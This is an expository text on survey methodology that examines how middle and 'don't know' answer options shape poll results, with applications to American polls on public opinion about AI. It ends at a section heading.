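Polls that disagree about the level of opinion can still agree about how far it has moved. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports 44% more harm, 38% more good and 18% no opinion in April 2025, and 55%, 34% and 11% in March 2026. Among people who gave an opinion, the negative share rose from 54% to 62%. On the latent scale, that is a fall in average opinion of 0.21 standard deviations, with a margin of roughly ±0.13 if the 2025 sample was about as large as the 2026 one. Gallup's average fell by almost the same amount, 0.19, between May 2025 and May 2026. The two estimates are close even though Gallup's question has a middle option and Quinnipiac's doesn't, and their ratios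 of negative to positive answers differ by a factor of nearly three. Pew's average moved by only about 0.05 in the same year.

The ABC News and Washington Post polls used to be telephone surveys, and Ipsos now runs them online. Ipsos prints the old telephone figures separately, under the words "Compare to", and warns that differences may come from the change of method. A pollster who wants to change the answer options can do better by giving the old version to a random half of a sample and the new version to the other half. The difference between the halves then measures the effect of the options.

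## Experiments that add or remove a middle option

In a split-ballot experiment, survey researchers give random groups different versions of one question. For example, in *A comparison of response effects in self-administered and telephone surveys*, Bishop, Hippler and colleagues (1987) asked some students whether penalties for using marijuana should be "more strict" or "less strict", and offered other students a third answer, "about the same as they are now".

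The design is seriously limited because it compares two versions of a question with each other and not with the truth, as Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*. Researchers can't check a person's real opinion on marijuana, for example, so the experiment usually shows how much the format changes answers without showing which format is better.

### Where the extra middle answers come from

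Donald Rugg and Hadley Cantril published some of the earliest of these experiments in 1944. They found that many more people give a middle answer when the question offers one, and later experiments have found the same. When the question doesn't offer one, interviewers usually still record a middle answer if someone volunteers it, but few people do.

Stanley Presser and Howard Schuman tested a middle answer on several American issues around 1980, including whether marijuana laws should stay "the same as now" and whether the country gave "the right amount" of foreign aid. Offering the middle answer raised its share by 10 to 20 points, and both sides lost people in proportion to their size. If 60% want stricter laws and 30% want looser ones, a middle answer that takes a third of each side leaves 40% and 20%, so the first side is still twice as large. Ayidiya and McClendon got similar results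 by mail in 1990.

Adding a middle option sometimes changes the balance between the two sides, so a reader can't always ignore the middle and compare the sides. Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980), in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*, ran six split-ballot tests and found that the middle answer gained between 15 and 49 points. Three of the tests used a question with one positive, one neutral and one negative answer, and the balance changed in two of those. George Bishop also found in 1987 that a middle answer could change the balance. Graham Kalton and Howard Schuman, whose own experiments disagreed, called the finding of an unchanged balance "comforting" in their joint 1982 review, but noted that it had not held in two of Kalton's tests.

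Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how many people chose the middle option. Suppose opinion follows a bell curve with its average about half a standard deviation on the negative side, as in the earlier estimate for Gallup's 2026 poll. The table shows what happens when a pollster adds a middle option that covers a narrow or wide part of the curve.

| Middle answer | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative share of those who take a side |
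|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | – | 30% | 70% |
| Narrow | 61% | 17% | 22% | 74% |
| Wide | 39% | 52% | 9% | 81% |

The larger side becomes more dominant because it has more people far from the centre, whom the middle answer doesn't attract. With two groups of 600 people, the margin of error for a change in the last column is between five and six points, so an experiment would probably miss the four-point change from a narrow middle and detect the 11-point change from a wide one. Presser and Schuman's middle answers gained 10 to 20 points, and Kalton's gained up to 49.

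The curve can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts that the larger side always gains, whereas *Middle alternatives revisited* describes the changes that Kalton and Bishop found as small and without a consistent direction. People can also see a middle answer as closer to one side. Someone who mildly favours stricter marijuana laws may accept "the same as now", while someone who mildly favours looser laws may see the current laws as the problem.

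Opinion on AI doesn't seem to follow the proportional rule either. On Quinnipiac's two-sided question in March 2026, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. If Gallup's balanced answer had drawn the same fraction from each side, the 48% who took a side in May would have split into about 30% for harm and 18% for good, but the actual split was 39% to 9%. Only a split-ballot experiment on AI could show how much of that difference the middle answer causes.

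Comparisons between groups seem safer than comparisons between formats. Kalton and colleagues checked whether the middle answer attracted some social groups more than others and found few significant differences. If the same is true of questions about AI, a gap between young and old adults in Gallup's poll would change less with the format than the national percentages would. Kalton and Schuman still warn against assuming this without checking, because the percentages change so much.

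### Where people go when the middle disappears

In a public opinion survey that Johns published in 2005, 26.6% of respondents chose "neither" when it was offered. *Rating scales with or without a midpoint* (Chyung, 2025) compares those results with a version that lacked the option. In that version, most of the answers that would have been "neither" seem to have gone to plain "agree" and "disagree", and few to the "strongly" answers. People without a middle option apparently choose the next mildest answer.

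That inference compares different groups of people. Kankaraš and Capecchi could follow individuals, because 1,606 Americans answered personality questions both with and without a neutral option. When people who had chosen the neutral answer no longer had that option, more than 90% of their answers moved to "agree" or "disagree", and the rest moved to an extreme. They also tended to move in the direction most of the sample favored. On questions about confidence in their own abilities, for example, most people agreed, and so did most of the neutral group without the neutral option. If people answer questions about AI in the same way, more of those who chose the middle option would move to a negative answer than to a positive one.

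Ambivalent people may follow a different pattern from people who don't care. In a 2002 study of consumers, Stephen Nowlis, Barbara Kahn and Ravi Dhar argued that when there is no neutral answer, people with mixed feelings find it uncomfortable to choose, so they focus on the most important feature rather than picking a side at random. Removing the neutral answer therefore helps a product that is excellent on the important feature and poor on a minor one, relative to a product that is average on both.

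The nurse who welcomes tumour detection but fears for her son's job could answer "equal amounts of harm and good" without deciding which matters more to her. If the pollster removed that answer and left only two, she would probably think of her son and choose "more harm". The poll would then count her as a critic of AI, just like someone who sees no good in it. The fisherman, who doesn't care, might choose either answer.

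### Do people in the middle have a hidden lean?

According to Krosnick's account of satisficing, people who choose the middle answer often lean one way and would discover it if the question made them think a little longer, which is a reason to leave that answer out. The opposing view is that many people really are near the centre, and that forcing them to take a side records opinions they don't hold.

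*Middle alternatives revisited* explains that split-ballot totals can't show whether people who choose the middle option hold a middle position. Suppose 30 people in 100 choose the middle when it is offered, and all 30 take a side when it isn't. They could be people with a lean who chose the middle to avoid effort, or people at the centre whom the version without a middle option misrepresents. The percentages would be the same either way, so researchers need a separate test of the quality of the answers.

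Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009), in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*, tested criterion validity, or how strongly an answer predicts other answers that it should predict. For example, Americans who approved of President George W. Bush should have tended to want more military spending. The researchers first offered three answers, such as "approve", "disapprove" and "neither approve nor disapprove". They then asked follow-up questions, a method known as branching, to find out how strongly people on either side felt and whether people in the middle leaned one way.

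If people who chose the middle option had been hiding real opinions, asking which way they leaned should have revealed those opinions and made the answers better predictors of the other attitudes. The table shows how much each added question changed criterion validity, in percentage points, in two surveys from 2006.

| Added question | Internet, 881 people | Telephone, 675 people |
|---|---|---|
| People on a side choose between two strengths | +2.0 | +3.5 |
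| They choose among three strengths instead | +1.8 | +6.2 |
| People in the middle say which way they lean | −0.8 | −2.4 |

The loss of 0.8 points could easily be chance, but the loss of 2.4 points is larger than chance would normally produce. Grouping the leaners with the mildest people on each side didn't help in either survey. Internet respondents took 56.6 seconds to report three attitudes with the lean question and 48.3 seconds without it. Malhotra and colleagues concluded that people who placed themselves at the midpoint generally belonged there.

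They suspected that a vaguer middle answer might attract more people with a slight lean, since "about the same" covers a wider range of views than "the same". They checked this with older surveys from 1989 and 1990 on subjects such as military spending and sanctions against South Africa. The lean question brought no gain there either.

This result is striking partly because Krosnick, who developed the satisficing account, helped to produce it. But a lean question can uncover only a hidden lean, so it can't detect people who chose the middle because they had no opinion. The result is also limited to topics that Americans had heard debated for years, and an opinion about the president is easier to report on the first try than an opinion about AI.

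Party identification is an exception that may matter more for AI. Americans who call themselves independent but feel closer to one party vote almost exactly like weak supporters of that party, so asking independents which way they lean is informative. Malhotra and colleagues explain that party identification involves feelings about two things, the Republicans and the Democrats, while each of their own questions concerned only one. "Artificial intelligence" covers medical software, chatbots, automated hiring and much else. If people judge it as several things, a lean question might be more useful than it was in questions about President Bush.

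Wang and Krosnick (2020), in *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity*, examined six telephone surveys and found that the value of a middle answer depends on its wording. They again tested validity, or how well an answer measures the opinion behind it. Removing "about equally" from questions that compared two conditions lowered validity, as did removing "fair" from a rating scale. When the middle answer was "neither good nor bad", asking people whether they leaned one way improved validity, but the gain was barely distinguishable from chance.

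"About equally" is close to Gallup's "equal amounts of harm and good" and Pew's "equally concerned and excited", so the evidence for keeping a middle answer is strongest for the kind these two long-running AI polls use. People who choose the middle seem more likely to have a hidden lean when the option is "neither good nor bad", which Napolitan News Service offered when it asked about programs like ChatGPT.

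Other researchers have tested reliability. Reliable answers contain little random error, so the same person tends to give the same answer again. O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic, in *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, used an experiment in the 1992 Eurobarometer, a survey of European countries. People agreed or disagreed with statements about science and technology, with or without a middle answer. The middle answer reduced random error and did not change validity. Kankaraš and Capecchi also found slightly higher reliability with a neutral option, 0.83 compared with 0.82 without it, on a scale that ends at 1.

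The sociologist Duane Alwin's work suggests the opposite for very short scales. He compared large numbers of survey questions and found that those with three answers, also the number in Gallup's and Pew's AI questions, were less reliable than those with two. He attributed this to the ambiguity of the middle answer. Scales with four and five answers were about equally reliable.

These results needn't contradict each other. A person who leans slightly negative may choose "more harm" every time if there are only two answers, but alternate between "more harm" and "equal amounts" if there are three. Her answers are then more consistent with two options, but they put her in the same group as someone who wants AI banned. That matters little if a poll is only meant to show which side is larger, but it makes the two-answer version unsuitable for tracking how many people are near the centre.

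*Examining the Inclusion of Neutral Response Categories Using an Item Response Theory* (Mariano, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment in which the RAND Corporation asked teachers about the climate in their schools. Item response theory uses all of a person's answers to estimate their position on a latent scale, then calculates how likely people at each position are to choose each answer to a given question. A neutral answer works as intended if it is the most likely choice somewhere along the scale. If people chose it carelessly, their positions would be scattered and it might not be the most likely choice anywhere.

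On nearly two thirds of the questions, a well-defined group preferred the neutral answer, according to *Should Survey Likert Scales Include Neutral Response Categories?* (2024), a US Department of Justice summary of the study. That group's position varied from question to question, even within one scale, so a neutral answer didn't always reflect the same opinion. The researchers recommend offering a neutral answer and always telling readers whether the survey did so.

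Together, the tests favour keeping the middle answer, at least where people know the subject. Teachers know their own schools, and nearly everyone in 2006 had an opinion of the president. When the subject is unfamiliar, the middle answer is more likely to include people with no opinion.

### "Don't know" as another home for the same people

Pollsters can give these people a separate answer, such as "no opinion". Kalton and Schuman describe experiments in which Schuman and Presser asked for views on proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. When the question didn't include a "no opinion" answer, 30% of people gave an opinion. When it did, 10% or fewer gave one. A stronger version first asks whether people have an opinion on the subject, which typically raises the "don't know" share by 20 to 25 points. Among people who still gave an opinion, the balance of opinion was usually about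 the same as before.

Adding a "don't know" option draws more people from the middle than adding a middle option draws from "don't know". In Presser and Schuman's experiments, offering a middle answer reduced "don't know" by only about two points on average, too little to distinguish from chance. In Wetzelhütter's experiment with Austrian students, adding "don't know" drew many people away from the midpoint, but adding a midpoint to a scale with "don't know" reduced "don't know" by only one to three points. People who are ready to admit ignorance will mostly do so whether or not there is a middle option, and others will choose the middle unless the question makes it easy to say they don't know.

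Adding "don't know" changed the midpoint share most among students who hadn't voted in the student elections and presumably knew least about student participation. The change was much smaller among voters, who had more experience of the subject. A "not sure" option in an AI poll should therefore make the most difference among people who have rarely used AI or thought about it.

A middle answer that describes a definite position is a poor substitute for "no opinion". Bishop and colleagues asked students in Cincinnati and Mannheim whether defence spending should rise or fall, with either "continued at the present level" or "no opinion" as the third answer. Significantly more students chose the present level than "no opinion", in both countries and both by telephone and on paper. Similarly, 26.6% of respondents in Johns's survey chose "neither", but only 7% chose "no opinion" when he offered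 that instead.

Surprisingly, the 7% came from "agree". Adding "no opinion" to the version without a middle answer cut "agree" by 10.5 points, while "disagree" rose slightly. Some people without a view had evidently been agreeing because it was the easiest answer. On a two-sided AI question, such people would inflate whichever side seemed more natural to agree with.

Satisficers can use "don't know" too. In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that people with less education chose "no opinion" more often, as did people who put little effort into answering. It was also more common when people answered in secret instead of aloud, and on questions later in the survey. Omitting the option did not make answers less consistent over time or less responsive to changes in the question that ought to matter, as would be expected if people without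 opinions had been inventing them.

Krosnick and colleagues doubted that offering a "no opinion" answer improves data, and thought it could keep people from reporting real views. That worry is reasonable for surveys on familiar topics, but a poll about AI also needs a "not sure" option to show how much of the public hasn't made up its mind.

### Labels and layout

Small changes in the wording of a midpoint may have little effect on answers, even though in theory "neither/nor" suggests indifference and "partly/partly" suggests ambivalence. Höhne and Krebs (2020), in *Mismatching middle options*, gave 1,641 German smartphone users statements about ambition, such as whether they liked competing with others. The middle option was "agree moderately" for half of them and "partly/partly" for the other half. The share choosing it differed significantly on only one of five statements, at 41% and 36%.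 People who saw "partly/partly" gave slightly more positive answers overall, and the two versions were equally reliable.

Layout has equally modest effects. In 2004 Roger Tourangeau, Mick Couper and Frederick Conrad listed "don't know" and "no opinion" under a five-point scale, so that "too little" was the middle of the seven options. Answers shifted toward "too little", perhaps because some people took the middle option for the typical opinion. The shift disappeared when a dividing line or space separated the extra answers from the scale. In later German experiments the effect was weak or absent, and in one, with 4,679 people, the position of "don't know" made almost no difference.

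The order of answers matters mainly when people hear them rather than read them. Bishop and colleagues asked about building more nuclear power plants, closing them all, or operating only the existing ones. Telephone respondents were more likely to choose the existing plants when the interviewer read that answer last. In Mannheim the difference was 15 points, although the groups were small. Order made no significant difference on paper questionnaires. A change in the order of answers could therefore create an apparent trend more easily in a telephone poll like Quinnipiac's than in an online one.

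### When the question stays the same but the respondents change

Polling organisations try to avoid these problems by repeating a question word for word. That removes the effect of the format from the trend, because the same version attracts the same kinds of people each time. But the number of satisficers can still change while the wording stays the same. Krosnick's account predicts more of them when a question is hard, when people are less able to think it through, and when they have little motivation.

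A longer questionnaire should push people toward the middle option because they get tired. Moving an AI question from fifth to fortieth would probably do the same, even if the survey stayed the same length. Falling motivation has a similar effect. Members of a polling pool who once enjoyed giving their opinions may start to answer quickly just to get a small payment.

Growing familiarity with AI should mostly reduce the share of people who choose the middle option, because people who have already thought about the subject can report a view with little effort. But the share could also rise for a while, because people who used to answer "not sure" may start to feel they should have an opinion and choose the middle to appear to have one. In a poll without a "not sure" option, these people may have been choosing the middle all along, so familiarity would mainly move them out of it.

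These effects would have to be large to explain the whole rise in Gallup's middle share, from 50% in 2023 to 56% in 2024. Gallup's 2023 sample divided 40% negative, 50% middle and 10% positive. Suppose that 10 in 100 people chose the middle without thinking. If that group grew to 15 and everyone else kept answering in the same proportions, the result would be about 38/53/9. To raise the middle to 56%, the group would have to double to about 21. Nothing known about Gallup's survey suggests that respondents' effort fell that much within a year.

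If critics and enthusiasts are equally likely to satisfice, a rise in satisficing leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If only people with a slight lean give up, the middle of the bell curve widens and the ratio moves further in favor of the larger side. In Gallup's polls, the ratio of negative to positive answers was 4.0 in 2023, 2.4 in 2024, 2.6 in 2025 and 4.3 in 2026. It fell when the middle grew and rose when the middle shrank, which is the opposite of what the bell curve predicts. The simpler account doesn't fit either, because the ratio was far from constant.

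Satisficing could still have produced these numbers if it increased only among critics in 2024 and then declined among them in 2026, but that seems an odd pattern for tiredness to cause. More plausibly, some critics lost confidence in their judgement and chose a safe answer. The ratio can't distinguish this from a real change of mind, so a pollster would have to ask people who chose the middle option why they did.

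## Experiments that ask people why they chose the middle

Two research teams, one in Britain and one in Sweden, have asked people why they chose the middle answer. Their questions covered the European Commission, nanotechnology, genetically modified food, wolves and unemployment benefits, but not AI, so applying their results to AI polls requires some care.

### A follow-up question in Britain

For *Middle alternatives revisited*, the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 3,113 people across Britain face to face in April and May 2008. Interviewers filled quotas, so the sample resembled the population in age, sex, housing and work but wasn't random. The researchers randomly assigned the respondents to three groups.

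One group rated their satisfaction with the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. Another rated how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology, and the third said whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) foods outweigh the dangers. Everyone saw a printed card with five answers, including a neither/nor option in the middle. The card didn't mention "don't know", but interviewers recorded that answer if someone gave it.

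Anyone who chose the neither/nor option then had to explain the choice. They could answer "I don't really have an opinion on this issue", "I have an opinion which is right in the middle on this issue" or "neither of the above". People who picked the last option gave a reason in their own words, and trained coders sorted these reasons.

| | European Commission | Nanotechnology | GM food |
|---|---|---|---|
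| Positive answer | 14% | 50% | 20% |
| Neither/nor | 30% | 12% | 27% |
| Negative answer | 27% | 8% | 34% |
| "Don't know" | 29% | 30% | 18% |
| **Among people who answered neither/nor** | | | |
| No opinion | 79% | 84% | 69% |
| A view in the middle | 18% | 13% | 26% |
| Unclear | 3% | 3% | 5% |

The article's author manuscript swaps the nanotechnology and food rows. This section uses the order in the 2010 working-paper version of *Middle alternatives revisited*, which matches the counts in both appendices. The food figure for "no opinion" would be 74% instead of 69% if it included 15 people who gave no reason, as another of the study's tables seems to do.

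Sturgis, Roberts and Smith use the term "hidden don't know" for a middle answer from someone who, when asked about it, says they have no opinion. Asked about the European Commission, 29% of respondents openly said "don't know". Adding the hidden don't knows brings the total to 52%, and only about 5% of the whole sample had a view in the middle. A newspaper that reported 30% of Britons as neutral about the Commission would have overstated the share by a factor of five to six.

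"No opinion" is a broad category, though. Of the 57 people who explained their answer on the Commission in their own words, the coders counted 42 as having no opinion: 25 who simply said they didn't know, 13 who said they lacked information, three who said that what the Commission does doesn't affect them, and one who had no interest. But people whom the Commission doesn't affect are indifferent, like the fisherman who doesn't mind whether chatbots succeed, while people who lack information may be uncertain, like the shop manager who can't tell whom to believe about AI.

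None of the ready-made answers fit ambivalent people. The nurse who both values and dreads AI could have said her opinion was "right in the middle", which isn't quite true, or chosen "neither of the above" and explained herself. Only three of the 57 described a balance between good and bad or said it depended on the issue. Three others said the Commission doesn't have Britain's interests at heart. The coders classed this as neutral, although it sounds like a complaint.

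Hidden don't knows can also distort comparisons between groups. Sturgis and colleagues estimated how satisfaction with the Commission varied by sex, age, interest in politics and other traits, first counting every neither/nor answer as a midpoint and then leaving out the hidden don't knows. In the first analysis, men were significantly more satisfied than women. In the second, the estimated gap was two fifths smaller and no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample fell from 735 people to 479, which makes any gap harder to detect.

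### Who hides a "don't know"

According to the satisficing account, people choose the middle to save effort, so the least interested should do it most. Sturgis and colleagues expected that, among people with no opinion, those more interested in politics would choose it more often, because admitting ignorance to an interviewer is more embarrassing for someone who follows politics than for someone who never claimed to. The neither/nor option lets them avoid the admission without lying.

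They tested this by comparing people who said "don't know" outright with people who had no opinion but chose the neither/nor option instead. The table uses their counts to show what share of all the people without an opinion chose neither/nor. "Interest" means interest in politics for the Commission and in science for the other two subjects.

| People without an opinion who hid it | European Commission | GM food | Nanotechnology |
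|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly or very interested | 56% | 64% | 29% |
| Not very or not at all interested | 37% | 44% | 21% |

Interested people hid a "don't know" more often on all three subjects, though the difference on nanotechnology could have been chance. More educated people also seemed to hide it more often. In the working paper, which adjusted for age, sex and interest, people with a degree had 1.9 times the odds of hiding a "don't know" rather than admitting it on the Commission, compared with people with no qualifications. The odds were 2.8 times as high on GM food and 3.2 times as high on nanotechnology.

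The British follow-up shows that a large middle group can contain many people who have no opinion but are engaged with the subject. It doesn't refute the satisficing account, which is about people who have an opinion and don't bother to report it. The follow-up couldn't identify those people because neither of the two reasons it offered fitted them.

Americans in an experiment by Nadler and colleagues also seemed to find choosing the middle more respectable than admitting they had no opinion. Kankaraš and Capecchi report that participants given a five-point scale chose "neither" more often than others chose "no opinion" when it was offered alongside a four-point scale.

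### Printing "don't know" on the card

A more innocent explanation for the British results is that interested people may be better at following the interview's rule to pick an answer from the card. To test this, Sturgis and colleagues asked 2,084 new people the Commission and food questions in October 2008, and showed a random half a card that included "don't know".

| Share of all respondents | Commission, not on card | Commission, on card | GM food, not on card | GM food, on card |
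|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a side | 51% | 45% | 51% | 53% |
| Neither/nor | 25% | 24% | 28% | 25% |
| of which hidden don't knows | 20% | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| "Don't know" | 24% | 31% | 22% | 22% |

If interested people had chosen "neither/nor" only to follow the card, they should have moved to "don't know" once the card allowed it, but hardly any did. Averaged over the two subjects, the neither/nor share fell by 1.7 points, with a margin of about ±3.7 if the sample behaved like a random one. This result is consistent with no change or a fall of about five points, but not with a large fall.

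The extra "don't know" answers about the Commission came from people who would otherwise have taken a side. Sturgis and colleagues suggest that some people with a view may have chosen "don't know" as the easy answer when they saw the option, or that some people without a view may have picked sides at random when they didn't see it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Opinion of the Commission worsened between the two British surveys, so comparing them also helps show who became critical. Among people whose card had no "don't know" option, the dissatisfied share rose from 27% in spring to 38% in October, the neither/nor share fell from 30% to 25%, and "don't know" fell from 29% to 24%. The fall in the neither/nor share equals about half of the rise in dissatisfaction. The share with a real view in the middle was about 5% both times, while the share with no opinion, open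 or hidden, fell from 52% to 44%. So the net movement from the middle to the negative side came from people who had had no opinion before.

The share of Gallup respondents who chose the middle answer fell five points between 2025 and 2026, while the share who chose the negative answer rose eight. Without a follow-up question, nobody can tell whether the drop came from people who had weighed AI's harms and benefits and changed their minds, or from people forming a view for the first time.

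### Wolves and unemployment benefits

*Reasons for Choosing the Midpoint in Response Scales* (Lindgren, Lundmark and Martinsson, 2019) describes an online experiment that let people explain their answers in their own words. It took place in September 2018 with 9,056 members of the Swedish Citizen Panel, an opt-in panel at the University of Gothenburg. They rated two proposals, raising unemployment benefits and increasing the number of wolves in Sweden, on a five-point scale from very good to very bad. The midpoint read "neither good nor bad" for some people, "neutral" for others, and just the number 3 for the rest. Half of the groups could also choose "don't know".

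Anyone who chose the midpoint then typed an answer to an open question about why. The researchers sorted these explanations into seven categories, and one explanation could fall into several. They counted mixed views and a preference for the status quo as valid reasons for a middle answer.

| Reason for choosing the midpoint | Wolves, no "don't know" | Wolves, "don't know" offered | Benefits, no "don't know" | Benefits, "don't know" offered |
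|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed views | 18% | 20% | 28% | 35% |
| Keep things as they are | 24% | 28% | 19% | 21% |
| Lack of knowledge | 44% | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| No opinion | 14% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Unimportant issue | 17% | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| A positive or negative view | 3% | 4% | 16% | 17% |
| Doesn't know why | 4% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| **Only mixed views or keeping things as they are** | **27%** | **35%** | **35%** | **46%** |

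These categories match the states of mind behind a middle answer much more closely than the British ones do. On wolves, the most common reason was lack of knowledge. Few people said they had no opinion, which suggests that many of the British "no opinion" answers came from people who felt they knew too little to judge and had no better option. Indifference accounted for about one in six explanations.

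On unemployment benefits, a subject Swedes have had decades to form opinions about, about one in six people who chose the middle gave a reason that leaned to one side. These people appear to be satisficers, who were rare on the subject of wolves. Familiarity with a subject evidently changes which kinds of people choose the middle when they don't belong there, but doesn't eliminate them.

Even on benefits, when "don't know" was offered, fewer than half of the people who chose the middle gave only reasons that fit a middle position. This is the experiment's least favourable result for pollsters, because nearly everyone had a view on benefits and only 5% chose "don't know".

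### How many people "don't know" took out of the middle

In the charts for wolves, 41% chose the midpoint when there was no "don't know" option and 33% did when there was one. The 33% must be a share of people who gave a rating, because the five ratings add up to 99% without the 16% who answered "don't know". As a share of all respondents, like the 41%, it is about 28%.

Lindgren and colleagues coded reasons from 1,103 people in the version without "don't know" and 731 in the version with it, about a third fewer. If the groups were about the same size, that fits a drop from 41% to 28% much better than a drop from 41% to 33%. On benefits, the share choosing the midpoint fell from 22% to 20% of people who gave a rating, or to 19% of everyone.

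Offering "don't know" therefore lowered the share choosing the midpoint by about 13 points on wolves and about three on benefits. The drop seems to have come mostly from people without a real middle position. On wolves, about 11 of every 100 respondents chose the midpoint purely for proper reasons when "don't know" was missing, and about 10 did when it was offered. The number who chose it purely for other reasons fell from about 25 to 15. On benefits, about eight in 100 chose it purely for proper reasons without "don't know" and about nine with it.

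Lindgren and colleagues conclude that a "don't know" option reduces the problem less than many researchers believe. That is true of the 15 in every hundred people who stayed in the middle on the wolf question for other reasons, but it understates the option's effect on the 10 who left the middle. The balance between people for and against each proposal was about the same with or without the option.

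The team repeated the experiment in May 2019 with the same two proposals, but used only the "neither good nor bad" midpoint and sorted the explanations into new categories. The preliminary results for wolves were similar. The share who gave only unsuitable reasons fell from 55% to 46% when "don't know" was offered; in 2018 it fell from 61% to 54%. But ambivalence appeared in only 5% or 6% of explanations, down from about a fifth. The proposal hadn't changed, so much of that difference probably comes from the new categories. Estimates of ambivalence based on free explanations depend a good deal on who sorts them.

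In the repeat, the researchers asked everyone for reasons, including those who had called the proposal good or bad. Lack of knowledge came up in 48% of explanations for the middle answer when "don't know" was not offered, and in no more than 4% of explanations for any other answer. This also answers the objection that people may plead ignorance out of modesty when asked to justify any answer.

### Why the option worked in Sweden but not in Britain

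Offering "don't know" barely changed the share of people choosing "neither/nor" in the British survey, which used cards, but it cut midpoint answers about wolves by a third in the Swedish survey, which used screens. The difference in topic can't explain this, because far more people who chose the middle in the British survey had no opinion, so "don't know" should have attracted more people there.

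The difference between spoken interviews and on-screen questionnaires is a better explanation. British respondents could say "don't know" whether or not the card showed it, and about a quarter did. Printing it on the card made an existing option more visible. In the Swedish survey without "don't know", people who didn't know had to choose another answer on the screen or leave the question blank. Wetzelhütter found signs of both among her Austrian students. Offering "don't know" reduced the share of skipped questions by six to ten points, and it also reduced the share of midpoint answers.

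The two experiments agree fairly well when compared this way. Even when people can say they don't know, many of those with no settled view choose the middle. The British interviews allowed a "don't know" answer in both versions, but the Swedish survey allowed it in only one.

The interviewer probably matters too, since Krosnick and colleagues found that people choose "no opinion" more often in secret than aloud. The samples may also have mattered, since members of a volunteer panel have answered many questionnaires and are presumably familiar with the "don't know" option. An experiment that varied both the method and the option would show which of these matters most.

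### What happens when someone asks "why?"

Both experiments assume that people can report the reason for an answer they have just given. The 20 interviews behind *I have to pick a percentage now* suggest that this is a little optimistic. In it, Ken Cai Kowalski and Andrew Perrin distinguish what respondents mean to communicate from how they reason their way to a category. Two people who both mean that they haven't heard enough about a policy may choose different answers. One reasons that he therefore can't agree or disagree, and picks "neither", while the other reasons that the honest answer is "don't know".

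Kowalski and Perrin argue that middle answers become ambiguous during the interview itself, because of the flexible meaning of the categories and what people feel is expected of them in an interview. On that view, respondents partly work out what they mean by "neither" as they answer, and asking them why starts the process again. The British follow-up offered the option "I don't really have an opinion", and some people with a mild view may have chosen it as an easy way to end the conversation.

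Twenty interviews can't show how often any of this happens. Sturgis and colleagues concede that they had no other answers to check their corrected figures against, so their claim that the uncorrected figures are biased assumes that people answered the follow-up accurately. The Swedish repeat makes that assumption more plausible, because people who chose the middle described themselves so differently from everyone else.

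### How much of this applies to AI

The British researchers chose their topics because few people had views on them. They describe the results as a limiting case and expect fewer hidden don't knows on familiar topics. AI is no longer obscure, and *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the AI policy research centre GovAI, finds that awareness and familiarity have been rising, though unevenly.

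The share of people who openly say they don't know gives a rough way to compare AI with these subjects. It was between 18% and 30% in the British interviews about nanotechnology in spring 2008, and in Sweden it was 16% on wolves and 5% on unemployment benefits. In Annenberg's 2026 surveys, 8% or 9% of Americans were unsure about AI's impact on the country, and between 13% and 19% were unsure in Pew's questions about the next 20 years. AI in general seems to fall somewhere between unemployment benefits and wolves, and nanotechnology in 2008 is a poor comparison.

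If Gallup's balanced answer had the British rate of hidden "don't knows", between 36% and 44% of American adults would have no opinion on whether AI does more harm than good. That is hard to believe, because by the earlier estimate about seven in ten people in Gallup's 2024 middle group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Most of them therefore had at least one definite expectation about AI.

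The Swedish results give a more reasonable range. Offering "don't know" reduced midpoint answers by a seventh on benefits and by about a third on wolves. Gallup's question resembles the Swedish version without "don't know", because people answer it online and the published figures have no unsure column. A similar reduction would bring Gallup's 2026 figure of 52% down to between 35% and 45%. The smaller reduction, seven points, is close to the share who were unsure in Annenberg's surveys.

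Pew's question about concern and excitement works in nearly the same way, but its few telephone interviewers can record "don't know" without reading it out as an option (questionnaire in Pew Research Center, 2025).

Labeling the midpoint "equal amounts of harm and good" should further reduce the number of people who choose it to hide a "don't know", because a person with no view can truthfully choose a neither/nor option but not a balanced one. People who hide a "don't know" to avoid embarrassment seem to care about not lying, so a balanced option should suit them less. But it may also sound wise and moderate, which would appeal to people who feel obliged to have an opinion. Sturgis and colleagues recommended research on midpoint labels with a clearer meaning, and the natural test would be to ask a follow-up question after a balanced option. The Swedish team tried three labels, but its results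 combine them.

Older AI questions with a neither/nor option are more likely to count people without a settled view as neutral. *Support for AI Development* (2024) cites a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe in which 28% of Americans neither supported nor opposed the development of AI and another 10% didn't know. If those 28% had the same reasons as the Swedes who rated wolves with a "don't know" option, about 10 percentage points held a real middle position and about 15 chose it purely for other reasons. Together with the 10% who didn't know, about a quarter of Americans would then have had no settled view in 2018.

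Narrower questions about AI can still be as unfamiliar as nanotechnology was. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a nine-country survey that asked six questions about military uses of AI and offered a "cannot assess" answer. Some people answered none of the six, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". The rate of "cannot assess" answers ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, while only 1% to 3% in any country left the questions blank. If a French poll on military AI replaced "cannot assess" with a neither/nor option, many people with no view could easily choose the middle.

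The British finding about interest also weakens one argument for taking the balanced answer at face value. In Annenberg's summer survey, light users of AI gave that answer more often than non-users (39% against 22%) and were less often unsure (7% against 15%). But users may feel they ought to have an opinion and so be less willing than non-users to admit they lack one. In the extreme case, light users would lack a view as often as non-users, and 8% of them would be hiding it by giving the balanced answer. Without them, 31% of light users would still give that answer, so hiding could explain at most about half of the gap.

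For the same reason, the middle could grow as AI becomes a bigger public issue, even if nobody's opinion changed. If 20 in every 100 people had no view on AI, and they hid this by choosing the middle as often as uninterested Britons did when asked about the Commission, about seven would be in the middle. If they came to feel as involved as the interested Britons did, about 11 would be, which would add four points to the middle and take four from "not sure". This shift could happen only in a poll that offers both answers. Pew's question about jobs offers both, and both shares fell between 2024 and 2026.

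### The follow-up that AI polls lack

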